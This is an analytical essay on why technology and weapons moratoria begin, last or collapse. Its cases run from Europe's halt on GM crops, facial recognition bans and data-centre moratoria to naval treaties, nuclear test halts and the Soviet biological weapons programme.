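The cases are more useful for explaining how restraint lasts once it has begun. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have reason to keep refusing. A halt can also create part of its own justification. Korzekwa notes that American and French reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when costs began to rise. Regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn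 how to build reactors cheaply and safely, and the resulting expensive reactors were easier to reject.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state to keep out new competitors or to suppress a substitute for its product, as when butter producers sought restrictions on margarine.

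According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took the mechanism from another economist, Mancur Olson. A rule that costs each consumer a few dollars and earns a few producers millions gives the producers far more reason to lobby. They are also few enough to organise, while most consumers never learn what the rule costs them. Politicians hear mainly from the producers and side with them.

Stigler's theory became known as the theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article. According to a later assessment in ProMarket, he overclaimed with "as a rule". *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version by his colleague Sam Peltzman. Rules that protect people can still favour large firms, which can bear the cost of complying more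 easily. Drug-safety testing puts small drug companies at a disadvantage in this way, and the American banking reforms of 2010 did the same to small banks.

When AI companies ask for slower development, critics accuse them of regulatory capture. The charge is easy to make because almost any restriction helps somebody's business. To establish capture, critics would have to show that the firms that gained had worked for the restriction, and that it would have been weaker or absent without their efforts.

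### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

The European halt to genetically modified crops lasted about six years, and no legislature voted for it. Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a new modified crop needed a risk assessment and then European-level approval, which a large enough group of governments could block. A safeguard clause also let a country keep out an approved crop that it had justifiable reason to think dangerous.

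Approvals of modified crops stopped in 1998. The twelve governments that announced a halt the following June asked for stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing. They could keep the halt going just by refusing approvals, without passing anything, because supporters of modified crops needed a majority to restart the process. By January 2004, 22 products were waiting for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010).

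The governments were following public opinion, which had turned against genetically modified crops in several countries. British officials had insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, but in 1996 evidence emerged that they probably could. Dioxin turned up in Belgian meat and eggs in 1999. Neither scandal involved modified crops, but both made official assurances about food harder to believe. Green parties had joined the governments of Germany and France, and protesters were wrecking field trials. Russian state media also promoted doubts about modified crops, but mostly much later.

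The EU adopted new rules in 2001 and 2003, and in May 2004 it approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta. The blocking governments had named conditions that legislators could meet, which helps explain why the halt ended. The halt did little to settle the argument about safety. Herzog and Parson observe that the EU could not use it to study the risks because it never acknowledged a moratorium, and that opponents distrusted the expert body anyway. They suggest that the halt may have calmed the dispute by exhausting both sides.

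#### The trade case

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU denied it (summarised in WTO, 2006). The moratorium had caused "undue delays", as had the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. The panel also ruled against six member states' bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because none of the bans was based on an adequate risk assessment.

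The complainants lost several other claims. The panel did not find that the EU-wide moratorium broke the rule that food-safety measures must be based on science, and it did not rule on whether genetically modified crops were safe. A government could therefore read the decision as an instruction to process applications faster.

Winning the trade case established that the moratorium was unlawful but changed little in practice. Lieberman and Zito note in *Contested Frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions and that modified foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later. Trade law could not make governments want the crops or shoppers buy them. The United States reserved its right to retaliate but held off. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for twice-yearly meetings with European officials.

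#### Who paid and who gained

American maize exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year before the halt, then fell to less than a tenth of that. One modified variety of maize was already legal in Europe, but American farmers grew others as well and did not keep the harvests apart. Almost any shipment might therefore contain an unapproved variety. The halt had little effect on exports of modified soybeans because the EU had already approved the main variety.

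Disdier and Fontagné (2009), in *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel*, estimated a much larger loss. They compared trade between many pairs of countries from 1994 to 2005 to infer what each exporter would have sold without the European measures. For the United States, the shortfall was $1.97 billion a year in 2003–05, about a quarter of its average exports of the products concerned. It was $350 million for Canada and $52 million for Argentina, which had taken care to authorise only varieties that its main customers accepted.

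The American figure is bigger partly because it covers cotton seed, oilseed rape and animal feed as well as maize, and includes national bans. It is also fragile, because for oilseed rape the method scales up very small sales about 2,000-fold to reach a loss of $267 million. The figure also leaves out sales that exporters made elsewhere. Disdier and Fontagné cite earlier research which found that exporters of Canadian oilseed rape and American maize soon found other buyers, so the loss to farmers was probably much smaller than the loss of European trade.

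Some European companies gained when Europe held back genetically modified crops. Insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops compete with pesticides. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues report in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015) that, around the year 2000, farmers were spending about 10 per cent less on chemicals and putting the money into modified seed. Many of the chemical suppliers that lost business were European, while most of the seed makers were American. Zilberman and colleagues consider this one reason for Europe's hostility to the crops.

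The European halt on modified crops fits Stigler's example of butter and margarine only up to a point. European companies, such as Syngenta with its sweetcorn, were also developing modified crops, and the chemical firms did not create the fear of bad food or organise the people who pulled up trial plots. European grain traders and feed manufacturers, a fairly compact group with money at stake, complained about shortages and high prices but did not get the rules they wanted. The seed companies were also compact and rich, yet they lost to a large, loosely organised public. Commercial interest probably made the halt easier to sustain, but little suggests it was the main cause.

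#### The rules in 2026

Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the growing of genetically modified crops without proving that the crops are dangerous. Farmers in the EU grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, but European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy. Opponents of growing the crops got much of what they wanted, and the feed industry kept its supply.

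There has been a separate dispute over newer techniques such as gene editing. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the law on genetically modified organisms, even if breeders had introduced no foreign DNA. The EU adopted lighter rules on 17 June 2026, but the European Commission says they will not apply until 17 July 2028.

The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes the two categories created by the new regulation. Plants whose changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will count as conventional once authorities verify this, although their seed must be labelled. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label on the food. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the first category, according to a Commission summary, and organic farmers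 may not use plants from either category. Crops containing genes from unrelated species, the focus of the original dispute, stay under the old law.

The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that companies will still be able to patent gene-edited plants. Small breeders may therefore avoid the expense of the old approval process but need a licence from a larger competitor.

### Police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis passed similar bans, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Civil-liberties groups led the campaigns, arguing that the software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and that even accurate software would let the police follow anyone through a city.

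Three large companies held back facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to legislate. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. At least two of the companies gave up little revenue, since IBM had a small share of the market and Microsoft said it was not selling to those departments anyway. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling the technology.

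Some of the public restrictions were loosened or expired after violent crime rose. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia's 2021 law barred local police from using the software without the legislature's permission, and lawmakers gave that permission, with conditions, a year later. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. San Francisco and Boston kept their bans.

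The company pauses lasted better, at least formally. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had a project using Amazon's Rekognition software, but Amazon said this did not break the moratorium. Microsoft kept its restriction and in 2024 also barred American police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM came closest to a reversal. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

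The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had also got around the bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. City bans don't bind federal agents, and by 2025 immigration officers were using a phone app to identify people on the street by their faces.

Regulatory capture explains very little of this. No rival industry stood to gain from the city bans, and the companies that paused gave up customers to competitors. Olson's reasoning about small, organised groups explains more. Police departments wanted the software back, had access to the same councils that had banned it, and could cite specific unsolved crimes. A ban mostly benefits people the police would otherwise have misidentified or followed, and few of them will ever know they benefited.

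### Data centres

The campaign against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, has spread to places with very different politics. Residents object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland, but their main fear is that they will pay for new power stations through their electricity bills. Some also want to slow AI itself.

Most of the successes against data centers have been local. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and by January 2026 at least ten cities and counties in Georgia had adopted moratoria. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the security company 10a Labs, valued the projects blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025 at $98 billion,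 most of it in projects that were delayed rather than blocked. The total for roughly the ten months before was $64 billion.

A local refusal can also move a project a short distance. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer then redesigned the project to use less water and pursued it outside the city limits.

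By the spring of 2026, state legislators had introduced bills for a data centre moratorium in at least eleven states. Democrats sponsored the bills in Georgia, Vermont and Virginia, and Republicans sponsored those in Oklahoma and Maryland. Data Center Watch had already found that 55 per cent of officials who opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45 per cent were Democrats. Maine's legislature went furthest, voting in April to stop approvals of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project planned at a closed paper mill.

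Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, shortly after more than 230 environmental and other groups had done so. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction until federal law protected workers, consumers and the environment. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The difference between local and national results is what one would expect from Olson's argument. In a county, the neighbours are the compact group. They live beside the site, can fill the hearing room and may decide the next election. A developer can often look for land elsewhere, so it has little reason to fight one refusal indefinitely. A statewide stop threatens every developer, along with construction unions and towns that were counting on the tax revenue, so they all have a reason to organise.

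Companies that already own data centres could profit if nobody else could build, because they could charge higher rents for scarce space. This is the sort of benefit Stigler had in mind, but the industry has fought the moratoria because its largest firms would much rather expand than charge more for what they have. Homeowners and electricity customers are more plausible winners. Whether customers save money depends on who would have paid for the new power lines and generators. A data centre that covers those costs can lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of the existing network.

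### A moratorium on regulation

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state regulation of AI rather than on the technology itself. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the measure to federal money for broadband, so that states could refuse the moratorium by giving up that money. A proposed compromise of five years, with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children, collapsed within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

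Supporters said that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. The compliance argument has some force and, by Peltzman's reasoning, applies most to small companies. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules ready to replace the ones it wanted to suspend. These opponents included 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, who were defending their own powers as well as the laws.

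The proposal took a similar form to the moratoria that its supporters would have opposed. It had a fixed term, it bound people who had not agreed to it, and its backers presented it as time to work out a better policy. But it would have made the public wait for rules while developers continued their work.

It is also the closest match to Stigler's theory among these cases. Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the measure, would have gained directly from it and were few enough to coordinate, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year version. Yet they lost by a nearly unanimous vote. Stigler's mechanism relies on voters not noticing, but by July the provision was widely known, and governors, parents' groups and musicians' organisations were campaigning against it. The industry did better with a less visible process. In December 2025, after Congress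 had declined to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may deter legislatures from passing new ones.

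## What happened when one power stopped a weapon and its rival did not?

A government that holds back a commercial technology answers mainly to its own companies and voters. If it stops a weapon, it also has to guess what its rivals will do, and it may not find out for years. In the twentieth century, great powers stopped building battleships, testing nuclear weapons and preparing for biological war, sometimes by agreement and sometimes alone. Each time, at least one rival later resumed or had never stopped.

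### The battleship holiday of 1922

At the end of the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were competing to build battleships. Japan could least afford it. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, according to the naval historian John Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The US Congress was also tired of paying, and President Warren Harding called a conference in Washington largely because Congress had demanded one. On 12 November 1921 the Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, startled the delegates by naming the ships that each country should scrap.

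The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) limits capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements. Each of the three largest navies had six months to disable its surplus ships and eighteen to finish scrapping them. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but governments had to tell one another the dimensions of each new ship and the date they began it. Battleships were also hard to build in secret, because they took years to build and the yards were hard to hide. The agreement ran until the end of 1936, and a party wanting to leave then had to give two years' notice.

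Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength because they expected to lose a Pacific battle with less. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. Hughes agreed readily to the freeze because he expected Congress to refuse the money for bases there. Maurer judges that the exchange made Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

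The powers largely kept to the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships and competed in the ships it left unrestricted. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, so navies built more of them. It also let each power convert two unwanted hulls into large aircraft carriers, and both of Japan's conversions later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines.

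#### The crisis of 1930

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, but a second in London in 1930 succeeded. The first article of the London treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that the treaty allowed Japan 69.75 per cent of American strength in smaller warships as a whole but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers late, so Japan's actual ratio would be about 72 per cent in 1935 and fall afterwards. This was very close to what the Japanese navy had asked for.

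The chief of the Naval General Staff, Katō Kanji, would not accept it. At the Washington conference he had sworn that war with America started that day, and he had spent the 1920s building a faction against the treaty signed there. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi told the vice-minister of the navy that he would not let the London conference fail, even if it cost him his life. The emperor urged him to conclude a treaty quickly. Katō's side then argued that the constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, so the cabinet had no right to fix the size of the fleet against the advice of his naval staff. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the main opposition party and right-wing groups took up this charge, but public opinion and the last of the elder statesmen were behind Hamaguchi. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. Six weeks later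 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound the following year.

From 1933 Japan's new navy minister forced out the senior officers who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its ambassador told the State Department in a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Secretary of State Cordell Hull conceded, in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936, after Britain and the United States had refused them naval equality. In 1937, with the limits gone, Japan secretly began building the first of two battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

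#### Did the limits strengthen Japan's militarists?

Sadao Asada, a historian who worked from Japanese naval records, argues in his chapter for Goldstein and Maurer that the struggle of 1930 strengthened the treaty's opponents even though they lost. A ratio is also easy to use as propaganda, because anyone can see that three is less than five. Katō Kanji complained that the British and Americans had bound Japan hand and foot and thrown it into jail. In 1933 the prime minister, himself an admiral, traced the navy's turmoil to the quarrel between the two Katōs at Washington.

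Other evidence points to causes that had little to do with ships. The army seized Manchuria in September 1931 without the cabinet's permission. Long before 1922, the army and navy could already defy civilian ministers because they answered to the emperor. The Depression had also ruined many Japanese farmers and discredited the politicians who urged thrift and cooperation with the West. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity campaigns, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the events in Manchuria, and did not try to regain it until mid-1933.

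Without a treaty, the moderates would have had to outspend the United States, which was impossible, or refuse the admirals their ships with nothing to show in return. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was prime minister when Japan signed in 1922, told parliament that the agreement let him cut military spending. He was still resisting the services' budgets as finance minister in February 1936, when mutinous soldiers murdered him in bed. The limits helped moderates like Takahashi while they held office, but gave their enemies a cause once the moderates were losing. The London treaty probably did more damage than the Washington one, because Hamaguchi pushed it through over the naval staff's objections during a slump. But Japan's militarists had larger grievances and better opportunities elsewhere, and a ratio of ten to seven would probably not have kept them out of power.

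#### The military balance

Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that the naval limits made Britain and the United States rearm too slowly in the 1930s. This is only partly fair to say of the United States, because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties allowed. In the mid-1920s it authorised eight heavy cruisers but funded only two, and part of Franklin Roosevelt's building programme went towards bringing the fleet up to treaty strength.

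Critics have a stronger case against the freeze on Pacific bases. Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy's wartime historian, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, though Hughes had been right that Congress was reluctant to fortify them. The freeze also forced the American navy to plan for a war without forward bases. Dingman credits this restriction and tight budgets with pushing the navy towards the long-range submarines and better carriers it needed after 1941. Japan meanwhile spent heavily on giant battleships and neglected the defence of its merchant ships against submarines.

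### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The first moratorium on nuclear tests rested on little more than three governments' statements. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world in the 1950s. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain had planned tests of their own and went ahead with them. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made the same offer. All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, and together they carried out more than a hundred in 1958, a record at the time.

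The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November and then stopped as well. Nobody signed anything, and there were no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the West did. Even so, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that they were too small to count as tests.

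The moratorium lasted nearly three years. Herzog and Parson attribute its collapse to stalled talks, growing tension between the superpowers and France's first nuclear test, in February 1960. France had never joined the moratorium, but it belonged to NATO, so Moscow could present its test as a Western one. The timing owed more to the crisis over Berlin. As it worsened in July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note warning that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

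By early November 1961, the Soviet Union had set off more than fifty nuclear devices with a combined force of over 80 megatons (80 million tons of TNT). A single bomb on 30 October accounted for about 50 of those megatons. It was the largest man-made explosion ever, some three thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

#### What the Soviet Union gained

The huge bomb was mainly a demonstration, because it was too heavy for any missile then in service and a slow bomber would have had to carry it. The smaller tests mattered more, because they let Soviet designers try out new warheads and study how nuclear explosions might affect missile defences. President John F. Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains but had not achieved superiority. The United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons, and American intelligence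 had recently discovered that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the public had feared.

The Soviet Union's main advantage was surprise, since its scientists had weeks to prepare while everyone else thought the moratorium was holding. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks, but did not restart atmospheric tests until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. An informal moratorium gives an advantage to a government that plans to end it, because that government can choose the date, while its rival's laboratories have lost staff and let their test sites run down. The American disadvantage was temporary, since the United States carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

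The political effects were larger. Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection, and the episode became a standard argument against trusting Soviet promises. Khrushchev suffered less political damage abroad than one might expect. Leaders of the non-aligned countries were meeting in Belgrade on the day of the first test, and most of them criticised it only mildly. The UN General Assembly appealed to him not to explode the 50-megaton bomb, but he ignored it. The decision to resume testing pleased the Soviet armed forces, and no Soviet newspaper or parliament could question it. It also helped turn Sakharov against the system. He failed again in 1962 to stop a test he thought pointless, and later described that failure as a turning point in his life.

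#### The treaty of 1963

Attempts to ban all tests kept failing because underground tests were hard to detect reliably. Instruments can pick up an atmospheric explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and its radioactive debris shows that it was nuclear. An underground explosion produces mainly a tremor, which scientists then had trouble telling from a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a network of some 170 monitoring posts on land, with inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. New American data soon suggested that this network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. According to a theory published in 1959, a tester could also muffle the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity.

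The two sides then argued about how many on-site inspections to allow each year, though neither side's number had much scientific basis. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven, and Khrushchev would accept two or three because he suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He had ruled out another uninspected moratorium a little over a year earlier, but this one covered only tests that the Americans could detect from outside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban the next month, and negotiators finished it in less than two weeks. The August treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no debris crossed the testing country's borders.

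The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. To win over the military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and said the laboratories would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

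### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, without waiting for any promise from the Soviet Union. It would destroy its stocks and limit research to defence, such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon's officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little use because their effects in war were unpredictable and they worked too slowly to decide a battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If it went on perfecting a cheap means of mass killing, poorer countries that could never build nuclear weapons might copy it and threaten American cities. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, had made this argument for years. Giving up the weapons was also a popular act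 of restraint during the Vietnam War, when the army was being criticized for a chemical weapons accident that had killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

The renunciation made an international agreement easier. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons and has been in force since 1975. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

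#### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention and became one of its three official custodians, but it expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which supposedly made medicines and vaccines but secretly ran a network of laboratories and factories for the military. At its height the programme, including the institutes run directly by the defence ministry, employed tens of thousands of people.

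The outside world's one serious clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it mostly in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted both the programme and the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths. A team led by Meselson then confirmed the leak. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to outsiders, and the US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

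The American side also had a small breach, when a CIA official kept a few grams of toxin against Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed it in 1975.

#### What the renunciation cost

Critics of the renunciation can point out that the Soviet Union had a class of weapon that the United States had abandoned, and that for more than fifteen years American leaders did not know how large the Soviet programme was. Without a weapons programme of their own, American specialists may also have been slower to recognise what their Soviet counterparts could do. If war had come, soldiers and civilians would have faced diseases without adequate protection.

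Even so, the weapons were of very little use to Moscow. It never openly threatened to use them, and could not have done so without admitting that it had broken the convention. An attack on the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation whether or not the Americans had biological weapons. Keeping such weapons would have given Washington another way to retaliate, but hardly a better one. The Soviet programme also killed Soviet citizens and took money and talented biologists from civilian science, which badly needed both.

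The claim that Nixon's decision encouraged the cheating is weaker. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and the new genetics seems to have changed its leaders' minds in the early 1970s, when prominent Soviet scientists warned them not to neglect it. Many people in the programme also believed that the Americans had never stopped. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, said he believed this until he visited the old American sites in December 1991. American counter-intelligence may have helped to create the belief, since it had used double agents in the 1960s to feed Moscow false reports about secret weapons research. If Soviet leaders thought they were in a race, they can't have seen the American renunciation as a chance to gain a monopoly.

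The convention did help the Soviet Union in one way, because its public promise to give up the weapons made accusations of a secret programme sound like Cold War propaganda. Inspections might have made cheating riskier, but the Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors at that time, and even under a strict system they would have struggled to tell a vaccine factory from a weapons plant.

### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

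In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on its own. Gorbachev, who had been in power for less than five months, announced that the suspension would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He invited the United States to join and then extended the suspension several times.

President Ronald Reagan declined to stop American tests. His officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests, that the United States needed to test to keep its weapons reliable, and that nobody could verify a full ban. They also wanted to test devices for Reagan's planned missile defence. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet pause. In December 1986, Gorbachev said he would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and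 the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after a pause of almost nineteen months.

The halt did the Soviet Union little military harm. Its arsenal was near its peak and did not depend on any particular test. Some Soviet generals and weapons designers resented a halt that the Americans were ignoring, and Gorbachev had to justify each extension to them. In the United States, the gesture encouraged opponents of testing, who had already built a large movement for a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, but dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

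#### Seismographs at Semipalatinsk

The halt had a more lasting effect on the argument about verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near each country's main test site. Neither government was a party to the agreement, although the Soviet side could not have taken part without Gorbachev's approval. By July American seismologists were setting up instruments in a region of Kazakhstan that had been closed to foreigners for decades, within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site.

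When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. But they could record earthquakes and, later, chemical explosions, which showed how vibrations travelled through the local rock. These recordings were relevant to a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They had estimated the size of Soviet tests partly from experience in Nevada, where the hot, broken rock under the site absorbs more of the signal. The older, harder rock under Semipalatinsk lets more of it through, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance than the same one in Nevada. Many seismologists had argued for years that the accusations rested on a failure to allow properly for this difference, and the new measurements supported them.

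In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one nuclear test at the other's site, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 treaty with new verification rules. Private scientists had helped bring this about by showing that the Soviet government would allow foreign instruments near its most secret sites, which Western officials had long assumed it would refuse. Reagan had also helped by proposing that each side measure the other's tests.

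#### The American stop

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. Its main test site, in Kazakhstan, closed after mass protests, and in October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium. France followed in 1992, and Herzog and Parson write that this influenced the US Congress, which voted the same year to halt American tests until at least July 1993. President George H. W. Bush disliked the measure but signed it because the same bill paid for a large physics project in Texas. President Bill Clinton repeatedly extended the halt.

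In 1996, governments finished negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. It has never come into force because all 44 states that had nuclear technology at the time must ratify it first. The United States and China are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Voluntary halts have still held fairly well among the older nuclear powers. France broke its halt in 1995, met worldwide protests, and stopped testing for good in early 1996. In October 2025, when the American halt had lasted 33 years, President Donald Trump said he had ordered new tests to match other countries. His energy secretary said soon afterwards that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

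The United States gave up less by halting nuclear tests in 1992 than it would have in 1985. It had already carried out over a thousand tests, far more than any other country, and it could afford supercomputers and laboratory experiments to check its ageing weapons. A country that had carried out fewer tests would learn more from each new one. The Reagan administration had called a halt dangerous, but by 1992 a halt protected an American advantage, which is probably one reason it lasted.

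### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of this kind and asked other countries to make the same promise. Nearly forty have done so, including Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union. In December 2022, 155 states supported the idea in a vote at the UN General Assembly.

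Besides the United States, only China, India and Russia have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of the three has joined the pledge. China and Russia voted against the UN resolution. They object that the pledge lets the United States keep a capability it has already tested, and they prefer their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons in space. The United States replies that the draft has no means of verification and would not cover missiles launched from the ground.

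The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It had already shot down satellites in 1985 and 2008, and it still has the missiles. The pledge allows it to develop them further and to practise without hitting anything, and does not cover lasers or jamming. American companies and armed forces depend on satellites more than those of any other country, so they would lose most from a cloud of debris. Anyone with a good radar can detect a breach within hours.

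### What makes restraint cheap or costly

How much a country lost by stopping alone depended first on whether it had another way to do the same job. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Clinton could stop nuclear tests because he had computers and the records of a thousand past tests. Japan's admirals believed in 1930 that they had no substitute for heavy cruisers, and they treated a small shortfall in them as a disaster.

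Verification mattered less to the resulting military disadvantage than people usually assume. Biopreparat, the worst and best-hidden violation in any of these cases, barely altered the balance of power. The Soviet tests of 1961 broke no treaty and were visible to everyone, yet they gave Moscow at least a few months' advantage. Monitoring a rival helps only if there is time to respond, which in 1961 depended on how soon the Americans could get their own test sites working again. A country can reduce the disadvantage by staying ready to restart, as Kennedy promised to do in 1963, but readiness is expensive and can make rivals doubt that the restraint is sincere.

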